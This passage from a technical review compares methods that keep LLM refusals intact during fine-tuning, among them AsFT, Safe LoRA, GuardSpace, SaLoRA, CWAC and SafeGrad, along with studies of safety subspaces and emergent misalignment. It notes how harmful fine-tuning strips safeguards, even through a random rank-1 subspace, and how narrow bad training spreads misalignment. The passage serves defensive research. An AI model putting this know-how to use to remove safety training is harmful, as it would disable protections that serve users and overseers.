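*AsFT*, short for Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning, uses the alignment vector during training instead of afterwards. The method adds a penalty on the part of each update that lies outside the alignment direction:

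task loss + λ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖².

Ĉ has the same formula as in Safe LoRA, and the strength λ is 1 by default. AsFT argues that projecting only some layers disrupts features that the layers have learned to use together, and that a continuous penalty avoids this.

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The table gives how often a judge model marked answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, then task performance, both in percent.

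| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| News topics | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| School mathematics | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| General instructions | 20.4 / 49.8 | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 |

AsFT was safer and better at the task than Safe LoRA in all four cases. On news topics, it also stayed relatively safe as the share of harmful examples in the data rose. At 20%, the share of unsafe responses was 46.8% for ordinary LoRA, 20.0% for Safe LoRA and 6.0% for AsFT. Any λ between 0.1 and 10 worked about equally well.

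The judge may have wrongly marked some answers on the first two tasks as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it then answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 marked many of those meaningless answers as unsafe. Sentiment and topic classification also train a model to reply with a short label, so the same error could have occurred here. It is less likely to have affected the mathematics and general-instruction results.

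### Whether directions orthogonal to the alignment vector are dangerous

*AsFT* describes the safe region as a narrow basin, in which a model stays safe as its weights move along the alignment vector but quickly becomes unsafe as they move at right angles to it. This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' experiments, in which small steps in random directions left refusals intact. In a space of billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to the alignment vector.

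The way AsFT chose its second direction resolves the conflict. AsFT fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and used the resulting displacement. The figure that illustrates the narrow basin plots safety along the alignment vector and this harmful direction, while a companion panel shows the wide basin along random directions. The figure therefore shows that a direction found by harmful training is dangerous and happens to be nearly orthogonal to the alignment vector. The random steps show that most orthogonal directions aren't dangerous.

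*AsFT* reports that Llama-2 stayed safe when its weights moved 13 times as far along the alignment vector as they could along the harmful direction. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. Safety still has a limit along the alignment vector, because moving backwards by the whole vector turns the aligned model into the base model.

The team also argues that the alignment vector encodes safety because it is nearly orthogonal to the harmful direction. The cosine between the two averaged 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But the random figure is far too high. Random directions across 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, and even within one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it is about 0.0002. The harmful direction is therefore no closer to orthogonal than a random direction would be.

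The low cosine is evidence against the idea that safety lies along the alignment vector. If harmful fine-tuning broke refusals by undoing alignment, it would move the weights backwards along that vector, and the cosine would be clearly negative. A cosine near zero means that fine-tuning breaks refusals in some other way.

Many directions in weight space seem to lead to harmful behaviour, so a defence that blocks a few known ones leaves all the others open. *Safety Anchor* (2026) restricted harmful fine-tuning to a random rank-1 subspace by fixing one of LoRA's two thin matrices at random values and training only the other. The training still got past the model's safeguards. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, this method leaves 4,096 numbers to train. Training can search for the few combinations that produce harmful answers, whereas a random step would almost certainly miss them.

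### Why AsFT might work anyway

If most orthogonal directions are harmless, AsFT penalizes far more directions than it needs to. A harmful update whose cosine with the alignment vector is 0.00063 has only 0.00004% of its squared length along that vector. If the alignment vector counts as a single direction, as it does in the paper's cosines and figures, the penalty applies to practically the whole update. AsFT would then be almost the same as a uniform penalty on distance from the aligned weights.

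Under the matrix formula, however, Ĉ is the identity when V is square and invertible, so the penalty is zero and can't explain the results. If the implementation used Safe LoRA's fast matrix instead, Ĉ would be close to zero and the penalty would again be nearly uniform.

Two of the team's tests fit the uniform explanation. In the first, the team penalised movement along the alignment vector instead of away from it, and harmful answers stayed common at every penalty strength, as expected if updates have almost no component in that direction. The second tested a version for developers who have no base model, which finds the harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful data and steers training away from it. On the news task, this version left an average of 9.0% of answers unsafe, compared with 14.8% for ordinary LoRA and 3.2% for the standard method, which penalises movement in nearly every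 direction.

None of AsFT's six baselines is a plain distance penalty of the same strength. The closest is Lisa, whose penalty resets whenever training switches between safety data and task data. Until someone tests the plain penalty, AsFT's good results show that constraining the update helps, but not that the alignment vector is the right basis for the constraint.

### Testing whether these directions hold safety alone

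In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the premise directly on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

They built two candidate subspaces for each weight matrix, one from the alignment vector and one from safety tuning alone. For the second, they fine-tuned base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails and subtracted the base weights. In each case they applied SVD to the difference, took the k output directions with the largest singular values as the columns of a matrix U, and formed the projector P = UUᵀ. Because they could choose k, their projector, unlike Safe LoRA's exact one, did not have to equal the identity.

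The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update lies in the subspace:

energy kept = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

A projector onto (1, 1) keeps 9/10 of the energy (squared Frobenius norm) of the update 3M₁ + M₂. When the projector is exact, the fraction of energy kept is the square of Safe LoRA's similarity score, so a threshold of 0.35 corresponds to keeping about 12% of the energy.

The experiment compared the top k directions with two controls: k directions drawn at random from the same SVD, and the top k directions of a random matrix.

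#### Keeping only the alignment directions

The researchers fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They then projected each weight update into the candidate subspace and added the result back to the aligned weights. If the alignment directions were safe, projecting the harmful update should have removed most of its harm.

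The update energy that a subspace kept grew in proportion to k, and it was about the same for useful and harmful updates and for all three kinds of subspace. Harmful updates are therefore no further from the alignment directions than useful ones, so a low similarity score is not a sign of harm.

The kept parts had different effects, however. The table shows the scores with none of the update, a random half of the SVD directions, the top half, and the whole update. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after training on mathematics. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to AdvBench after training on harmful examples.

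| Model | Accuracy (%): none / random half / top half / all | Harmfulness: none / random half / top half / all |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 / 53 / 55 / 61 | 1.55 / 1.78 / 1.92 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 64 / 65 / 72 | 1.47 / 1.62 / 1.81 / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 74 / 76 / 81 | 1.30 / 1.53 / 1.66 / 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 23 / 25 / 36 | 2.80 / 3.37 / 3.51 / 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 25 / 26 / 30 | 1.74 / 2.09 / 2.61 / 3.41 |

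In all five models, the top half of the alignment directions preserved more of the harm than a random half did. Safe LoRA and AsFT assume the opposite. The top half also preserved more of the mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do.

The paper's claim that the directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally goes a little beyond the data. In Llama-2, the top half preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness and the random half preserved 21%. For accuracy, the figures were 60% and 50%. The gaps in accuracy are one or two percentage points, about the size of the sampling error on this test, and too small to show whether the two effects are equal. If they are unequal, the alignment directions amplify harmful behaviour more, which does not help the defences.

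The results for the other candidate subspace are weaker evidence because the safety tuning behind it was weak. The tuning lowered Llama-2's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's own aligned version scored 1.74. The tuned model still complied with many harmful requests, so directions taken from it may not reveal much about where good safety training is stored in the weights.

#### Removing the alignment directions

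The team then tried the reverse on a more realistic dataset, in which 80% of the examples were mathematics and 20% were harmful. They removed the top k directions from the update, keeping (I − P)ΔW, to see whether harmfulness would fall faster than accuracy, but the two fell together. Removing the top alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

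The team also tested keeping only some of the directions from the contaminated update. In Llama-2, the full update raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 25% accuracy and 2.15 harmfulness, and keeping a random half gave 26% and 2.09, so the choice of directions made almost no difference.

Keeping a random half of the directions in this model still preserved more than half of the accuracy gain but only about a quarter of the added harm. The smallest Qwen model showed a similar pattern, but the other models did not show it clearly. A method that merely shrinks an update can therefore appear to have found the harmful part. Any projection method needs a control that removes the same amount of the update in random directions.

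#### Comparing the updates with each other

A safety subspace might still exist elsewhere in weight space. If it did, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both change it, because alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and harmful fine-tuning undoes this. Fine-tuning on mathematics should change it very little.

To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues took the leading output directions of each update, enough to account for a chosen share of its energy, and measured how much the resulting subspaces overlapped. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, then

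overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average. For example, two random 1,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by about 0.24, so a measured overlap is hard to interpret without this baseline.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the mathematics update and the harmful update. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any of the five models.

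The mathematics and harmful updates both started from the aligned weights, while the alignment update started from the base weights. The shared starting point could make the first two updates look alike regardless of the training data. The models with only safety tuning provide partial evidence against this explanation, because their mathematics update overlapped most with the safety-tuning update, even though the two started from different weights.

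The measure can also miss the sharp directions that matter most for refusals, because it compares the directions in which updates are largest. Guo and colleagues looked at sharpness instead and found that refusals depend on fewer directions than science questions do. In their baseline model, the sharpest direction in each matrix accounted for 49% of the measured curvature on safety prompts, compared with 27% on science questions. Part of the gap may arise because refusals are more alike than answers to science questions. The two studies are compatible, because a few directions can dominate refusals and also matter for other abilities. However, Guo and colleagues cite Ponkshe and colleagues among the work showing that safety occupies a low-dimensional subspace, which is nearly the opposite of what Ponkshe and colleagues concluded.

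#### Comparing activations

The last experiment looked at activations instead of weights. The team ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model, recorded the activations at the last generated token, and used the same overlap measure to compare the leading directions of each set's activations. If models had a distinct region for harmful content, the two harmful sets should have overlapped more with each other than with mathematics. They did not consistently do so, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics.

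This is the weakest of the four tests. The leading directions of a model's activations reflect whatever varies most between texts, such as topic and style, and one harmful set contained questions while the other contained toxic statements. Earlier research has found that removing a single direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing. That direction could control refusal even if activations vary more along other directions. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a particular model, but they dispute the further assumption that these directions form a stable subspace that holds only safety.

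Scores on MMLU stayed within about a percentage point in two Qwen models under all the projections, and the models still refused only 3–6% of harmless prompts. The changes in harmfulness were therefore not a side effect of losing general ability or of refusing prompts indiscriminately. Projecting a single layer at a time separated safety from learning no better than projecting all layers. The weight-space results also held for a model aligned by direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

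### What the result leaves open

These experiments, on models of up to 7 billion weights, are strong evidence against the idea that the leading directions of the alignment vector form a linear subspace that encodes only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test nonlinear structure, so the safe region could still have a curved shape that no set of straight directions captures.

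Safety might also be separable from other abilities when weights or activations are expressed in different coordinates. Kim and colleagues accept that the two are entangled in the ordinary weights, so they rotate each matrix before freezing part of it. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper concludes from a theoretical analysis that a safety subspace can be recovered with arbitrarily small error from those features, but not from the original activations.

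How a model was trained to refuse may also matter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA produced changes whose main directions had a similarity of less than 0.1 to those of the original weights, compared with generally more than 0.4 when safety training updated all the weights. Using LoRA might therefore let a developer keep refusals more separate from the original weights' main directions from the start. However, the paper compared these changes only with the model's existing weights, and later fine-tuning could still move the model in the directions that safety training used.

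A subspace can be useful for protection even if it affects more than safety. Blocking weight changes within it preserves refusals but limits what the model can learn, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) built a constraint from the model's activations on harmful prompts instead of from the alignment vector. In Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K, adding this constraint cut the attack success rate from 52.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell only from 28.6% to 28.0%.

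### Later methods that still use the alignment vector

Some researchers have kept the alignment vector despite these findings. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace Safe LoRA's all-or-nothing projection with gradual shrinking. They take the leading input and output directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its energy, and split each LoRA update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and its outputs lie inside those directions. The block that is inside on both sides stays as it is. Each of the others is multiplied by

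1 / (1 + E_block / (E_inside + 0.05 E_total)),

where E is the squared length of a block, of the inside block or of the whole update. If each block holds a quarter of the energy, the three outer ones shrink to 55% of their length. If one outer block holds 97% and the others 1% each, that block shrinks to 6%.

The team fine-tuned two models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, then the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Both are percentages.

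| Model | Aligned | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.7 / 73.6 | 60.6 / 83.0 | 62.1 / 80.9 | 1.7 / 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 2.5 / 76.5 | 48.9 / 84.4 | 4.0 / 85.1 | 1.4 / 85.8 |

CSULoRA removed the damage in both models, and kept about 60% of the gain in instruction following for Llama and all of it for Gemma. With the same threshold of 0.5 for both models, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama, so a fixed threshold is evidently an unreliable way to choose which updates to correct.

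These results may not contradict the finding that safety and task performance fall together, because the task was instruction following. The alignment vector also contains instruction following, so an update that teaches it may lie unusually close to the directions that CSULoRA preserves. Mathematics or programming would be a harder test. Some of the benefit may also come from CSULoRA shrinking the update, since in Llama-2 keeping a random half of the directions reduced harm more than it reduced learning. Shrinking the whole update by the same amount, without using V, would show how much the alignment directions add.

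Marchenko Breneur and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work by Ponkshe and colleagues and describe their own safety subspace as a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or entangled with other learning. They offer their method as a practical correction without a guarantee. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *SafeTune*, calling the low-rank account of safety contested. They intend their software library to let developers test that account on their own models before relying on it. The library implements many repair methods, including LoX (Low-Rank Extrapolation), which aims to strengthen an aligned model's safety by pushing its weights further along a low-rank safety subspace.

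## Projections that leave the model's response to harmful prompts unchanged

The alignment vector is the change in weights from instruction and safety training, but its leading directions affect both useful and harmful behaviour. Another approach is to preserve how the model responds to harmful prompts. A model will keep refusing a prompt if every layer responds to it as it did before fine-tuning. A developer can therefore run harmful prompts through the aligned model, record each layer's inputs, and allow only weight changes that leave the layer's outputs for those inputs unchanged.

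### The null-space constraint

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let X be a matrix whose columns are the inputs that reach this layer while the aligned model reads harmful prompts, with one column per token. The layer's outputs are the columns of WX before fine-tuning and of WX + ΔWX afterwards, so they stay the same exactly when

ΔW·X = 0.

Every row of ΔW must then be perpendicular to every column of X. The directions perpendicular to all the columns form the null space. A weight change of any size whose rows lie in this space does not change the layer's response to the recorded inputs.

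A few hundred prompts can give X many thousands of columns, so most methods work with C = XXᵀ, which has only one row and one column per input dimension. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, prove that C can replace X because the two have the same left null space. (A different Peng and colleagues measured the safety basin.) If v is perpendicular to every column of X, then Xᵀv = 0, so Cv = XXᵀv = 0. Conversely, if Cv = 0, then ‖Xᵀv‖² = vᵀCv = 0, so v is perpendicular to every column of X.

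The eigenvalues of C show how much the harmful prompts use each direction. If u is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, then ‖Xᵀu‖² = λ, so λ is the total squared length of the inputs along u. Let the columns of Û be the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero or very small. The projector is then

P = ÛÛᵀ,

and replacing ΔW with ΔWP removes the part of the update that responds to directions the harmful prompts use. WSR-Tune rotates weight matrices into the same eigenvectors but freezes only selected coefficients, whereas this projector blocks every change along the directions it excludes.

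The smallest example has one harmful input, X = (1, 0)ᵀ. Then C has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and P keeps only the second direction. The update from the earlier example, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2) after projection. The projected update doesn't change the layer's output for the harmful input (1, 0), but it still changes the output for (0, 1) by the full (1, 2), so the layer can still learn from inputs along the second direction.

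### Choosing the cutoff

Real activations rarely leave any direction completely unused. If the harmful prompts supply more varied inputs than the layer has dimensions, every eigenvalue is above zero, and a projector that keeps only exact zeros blocks all learning. A practical method has to keep directions with eigenvalues up to some cutoff τ. The total change in the layer's outputs on the recorded inputs then satisfies

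‖ΔWPX‖² ≤ τ‖ΔWP‖².

Raising τ loosens this guarantee but lets fine-tuning change the weights in more directions. If 1,096 of a layer's 4,096 input directions fall below the cutoff, about 27% of the weight matrix's degrees of freedom remain available. Whether that is enough depends on the new task. If a mathematics problem's activations have only a small component in the directions below the cutoff, a given effect requires a large weight change. The bound grows with ‖ΔWP‖², so a larger change can also alter the response to harmful prompts more.

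### What happens when the input moves

The guarantee covers only the inputs in X, which the developer recorded before fine-tuning. Suppose that earlier layers change during training, and the harmful prompt now reaches this layer as (0.98, 0.2)ᵀ instead of (1, 0)ᵀ. The projected update now adds (0.2, 0.4) to the output, where it used to add nothing. Without the projection, the update would have added (2.16, 1.38), so the projection still removes about 83% of the length of the change. But the projection does not limit the size of the free column. If training makes that column ten times as large, the projected update adds (2, 4), which is longer than the (2.16, 1.38) that the original update would have added without projection.

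The input shift also passes through the original weights W. If W is the identity matrix, the shift alone changes the output by (−0.02, 0.2), even if fine-tuning leaves this layer unchanged.

The input could not shift in this way if every trained matrix met its constraint exactly, because the first layer would give the same outputs as before, the second would receive the same inputs as before, and so on through the network. Protection is only partial when the cutoff is above zero, when some trained matrices have no projector, or when a user sends a prompt unlike those in X. Response tokens may also be less protected if the developer recorded inputs only from the prompts.

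### GuardSpace

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, combines a null-space projector with a special starting point for LoRA. It has five steps:

1. Run 520 AdvBench prompts through the aligned model and compute C for each weight matrix.
2. Apply SVD to WC. The pieces with large singular values matter most to the layer's response to harmful prompts.
3. Multiply by C⁻¹ to recover W as a sum of pieces, and use the 128 with the smallest singular values as the starting values of the thin matrices B and A.
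4. Build the projector P from another 520 harmful prompts.
5. Replace W with W′ = W − BAP and train B and A in the combined weight W′ + BAP.

Because of the subtraction in the last step, the model starts training with exactly the same behavior as before. If P removes every recorded input, the term BAP also contributes nothing on harmful prompts later in training. This holds whatever values the optimizer gives B and A, because P is part of the layer's computation.

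The paper describes P as keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero but gives no numerical cutoff. If the 520 prompts average at least eight tokens, X has more columns than the 4,096 input dimensions of Llama-2-7B's attention matrices. Few eigenvalues are then likely to be exactly zero, so the implementation presumably treats small ones as zero, which would make the protection approximate.

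The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, mixing GSM8K problems with a growing share of harmful examples. Each cell gives the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marked as unsafe, followed by GSM8K accuracy. For the original model, these were 2.4% and 13.8%.

| Harmful share of data | Ordinary LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 / 24.6 | 2.4 / 23.2 | 2.8 / 26.0 |
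| 5% | 40.8 / 27.2 | 7.2 / 24.2 | 1.2 / 28.6 |
| 10% | 56.0 / 23.8 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| 15% | 34.0 / 22.4 | 15.8 / 23.2 | 2.8 / 22.4 |
| 20% | 60.0 / 24.6 | 20.8 / 24.8 | 2.4 / 24.4 |

GuardSpace kept the model about as safe as the original even with 200 harmful examples in the data, while AsFT got steadily worse. The drop to 34.0% for ordinary LoRA at a 15% share suggests that single runs vary a lot, but GuardSpace's advantage is too large and consistent to be explained by that variation. The accuracy comparison is less fair, because GuardSpace trained matrices of rank 128 while the ordinary LoRA runs used rank 8, which gave GuardSpace far more capacity to learn.

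Nearly all of the protection comes from the projector. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, using the projector with LoRA's usual initialization held unsafe answers to 5.2%, with 26.2% accuracy. Using the special initialization without the projector barely improved on ordinary LoRA.

The results carried over to two other models, though Gemma-2-9B was a poor test. It already solved 77.2% of the problems before fine-tuning, and every method compared lowered that score, including GuardSpace, which scored 70.2%. On Qwen-2-7B, GuardSpace reduced unsafe answers from 30.0% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by one point.

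Two further tests show the projector's limits. When the team built P from only 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe. With more than about 220 prompts, the rate settled at 4–6%. Too few prompts leave some of the directions that harmful requests use open to change. The unsafe rate also jumped when the team raised the rank of B and A to 1,024. The paper attributes this to the trainable part including weights important for safety, but an exact projector would preserve the response to harmful prompts at any rank. The jump is therefore consistent with a slightly inexact projector that lets through more change to that response when the trainable part is larger.

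The choice of prompts mattered less than their number. Projectors built from AdvBench, OR-Bench, a third set or a mixture all produced safer and more accurate models than AsFT. The paper calls the third set RealToxicityPrompts, but its citation and download link both lead to SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests.

These tests used plain harmful requests, and responses to jailbreaks may be harder to preserve. Jain, Lubana and colleagues found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) that safety training separates the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into clusters, and that jailbreaks produce activations closer to the safe cluster. A projector built from plain requests still allows changes along many of the directions that safe inputs use, so it may do little to preserve whatever resistance to jailbreaks the aligned model had.

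### Restricting outputs instead of inputs

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) applies its projector to the output side of the LoRA update. It runs harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and takes the 32 main directions of each layer's outputs, WX, as the columns of a matrix U. It then replaces the update BA with (I − UUᵀ)BA, which can't add anything to the layer's output along those 32 directions.

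This constraint allows the response to harmful prompts to change. If W is the identity matrix and X is (1, 0)ᵀ, the direction to protect is (1, 0). SaLoRA clears the first row of the example update, leaving rows (0, 0) and (1, 2). The harmful input then produces (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), which keeps the original component and adds a new one. But the constraint doesn't depend on the input, so if the input shifts to (0.98, 0.2), the update still adds nothing along the protected direction, although the original weights may.

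The constraint also applies to harmless inputs, so it can make learning harder. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA learned commonsense reasoning less well than plain LoRA. Li and colleagues solved this by starting B and A from parts of W that are active on the new task. SaLoRA's average accuracy at rank 16 was then 62.9%, compared with 59.2% for LoRA.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca at the same rank, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of harmful prompts with SaLoRA and 23.7% with LoRA. This test is fairly easy. The fine-tuning data were harmless, and the team built the projector from 70% of AdvBench, which contains many similar requests, and tested on the rest.

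Other teams have had less success with SaLoRA on data that include harmful examples. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 40.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 60.6% for ordinary LoRA, and 54.6% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 48.9%. They used only 64 safety examples, while the original work used roughly 300, which may explain part of the failure. The GuardSpace team also tried SaLoRA but left it out of their comparison because it did worse than every method they reported.

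CSULoRA, from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, restricts both inputs and outputs, but along directions taken from the alignment vector. It chooses how much to shrink each block of the update by minimizing the change from the original update, with a penalty on every block not fully inside those directions. With an infinite penalty, this would be a projection. The corrected update can have a higher rank than the original, so a final SVD step truncates it to the original rank. CSULoRA doesn't require ΔW·X to be zero on harmful prompts, so the null-space guarantee doesn't apply.

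### Constraining activations as well as weights

Peng and colleagues address the shifted input directly, with a method called CWAC (Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints). If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from W₀ by ΔW and its input from h₀ by Δh, the quantity it computes changes by

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀ + ΔWΔh.

The projector removes the second term. The team omits the third term from its analysis because it is the product of two changes, but it can be large when ΔW is large. In the worked example, the third term is the whole contribution of (0.2, 0.4).

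The team argues from this formula that constraining weights can't be enough, since activations might shift even if the weights hardly change. For a fixed prompt, activations can shift only if some weights change. But the argument is sound for a method that constrains some matrices and leaves others free, as CWAC does. CWAC trains all the model's weights but projects only the feed-forward output matrix in each of the middle layers.

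CWAC therefore adds a penalty on activations. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on text that was mostly harmful prompts the model refuses, and chose 100 of its features as critical for safety. At each fine-tuning step, the method runs a batch of harmful prompts and penalises any change in those features. Training the autoencoder took 6.5 hours on one GPU, and the two constraints then added less than 10% overhead to each fine-tuning run.

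The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on harmless data, averaged over three tasks. These averages were calculated from the paper's results for the individual tasks, because two of its printed averages don't match those results.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projection only | Activation penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
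| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The projection provides most of the protection. Adding the activation penalty clearly improved safety in two models and slightly improved it in Llama-2, but made Mistral less safe, although the paper concludes that neither constraint alone matches the combination on any of the four models. The penalty also raised average accuracy by about four or five points in every model, which is odd for an extra constraint and which the paper doesn't explain. The paper reports a GSM8K accuracy of about 70% for Llama-2-7B, far above the 24–41% that other teams reported after fine-tuning the same model. The accuracy gain and the high GSM8K score are both reasons to wait for a replication.

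CWAC was also less robust to harmful data than GuardSpace appeared to be. When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned with CWAC on film-review sentiment, 10.5% of its answers were unsafe with 5% harmful data in the training set, 22.6% with 20%, and 30.8% with 50%. With ordinary fine-tuning, between 73% and 82% were unsafe.

CWAC projects the gradient, whereas GuardSpace builds the projector into the layer, so the optimizer may undo part of CWAC's projection. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. The resulting step can change the model's response to harmful prompts even if a step along the projected gradient would not. Suppose the harmful input is (1, 2) and one row of the projected gradient is (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. AdamW's first step makes every entry about the same size, so the row becomes proportional to (1, −1), which is not perpendicular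 to (1, 2). Projecting the final step instead of the gradient would prevent this.

### Removing conflict from each gradient

A developer can also skip the layer inputs and compare gradients. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at every training step: g_task from the customer's data and g_safe from a small set of safety examples. If their inner product is negative, a step that lowers the task loss will raise the safety loss. SafeGrad then replaces the task gradient with

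g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

For example, if g_safe is (1, 0) and g_task is (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (0, 2). If g_task is (1, 2), the inner product is positive and SafeGrad leaves g_task unchanged. The method then adds ρg_safe, with ρ = 1 by default, so each update also trains the model towards safety.

SafeGrad's constraint is much weaker than the null-space one. For a single token with input x, the gradient of the safety loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Its inner product with an update ΔW is δᵀΔWx, which is zero whenever ΔWx = 0. An update in the null space therefore never conflicts with a safety gradient computed on the recorded inputs. An update can also avoid conflict while lying outside the null space, because SafeGrad removes only one direction from the weight space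 at each step. To first order, this keeps the average safety loss from rising, but the response to any one prompt can still change. However, SafeGrad recomputes its direction as the weights change, while GuardSpace and CWAC fix their projections before training.

The team tested SafeGrad by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on film-review sentiment data containing 5–25% harmful examples. With SafeGrad, 3.3–4.4% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 34.9–54.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 13.1–44.5% for Lisa. Average task accuracy was 93.7%, about half a point below ordinary fine-tuning. Results on two other models were similar.

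A good part of this success comes from the safety loss, which in SafeGrad is the KL divergence from the original model's outputs on harmful prompts. With ten safety examples, this loss gave 4.6% unsafe answers, while training on the prewritten refusals gave 31.5%. The team didn't run the KL loss without the projection, so the projection's contribution is unknown, and it may be small. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the cosine between the two gradients was −0.05, so the projection removed a component only 5% as long as the task gradient. The added safety gradient could easily matter more. The KL version used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

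Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, likewise remove the part of each task gradient that conflicts with safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) suggests why such methods need so few examples. It reports that safety gradients occupy a low-rank subspace, and that the gradient from a single refusal example closely matches that from a whole batch. Refusals to different prompts seem to change the weights in almost the same direction. GuardSpace needed more than 200 prompts because it has to cover the inputs themselves.

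### When projecting the weight gradient does nothing

All these methods assume that restricting weight changes will preserve the behaviour that depends on a subspace. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a case where this assumption failed in an experiment on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as reckless medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

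Nadaf first looked for directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that reflect what kind of character is speaking. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker. Directions found separately in four fields, including code and sports, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf fixed the subspace formed by these persona directions before any fine-tuning.

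The main test removed the subspace from the activations on every pass through the model during fine-tuning on bad advice. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions.

| Training condition | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank removed from activations | 27.5% |
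| Weight training, no filter | 26.7% |
| Weight training, persona subspace removed from the gradient | 26.6% |

The random control shows that removing an arbitrary subspace of this size isn't enough. But the control doesn't match the amount of activation removed, and a random subspace probably contains much less of it. Nadaf also considered whether the projection worked by damaging the model's usual assistant character, which overlaps with the persona subspace. Removing only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction still gave 0.0%.

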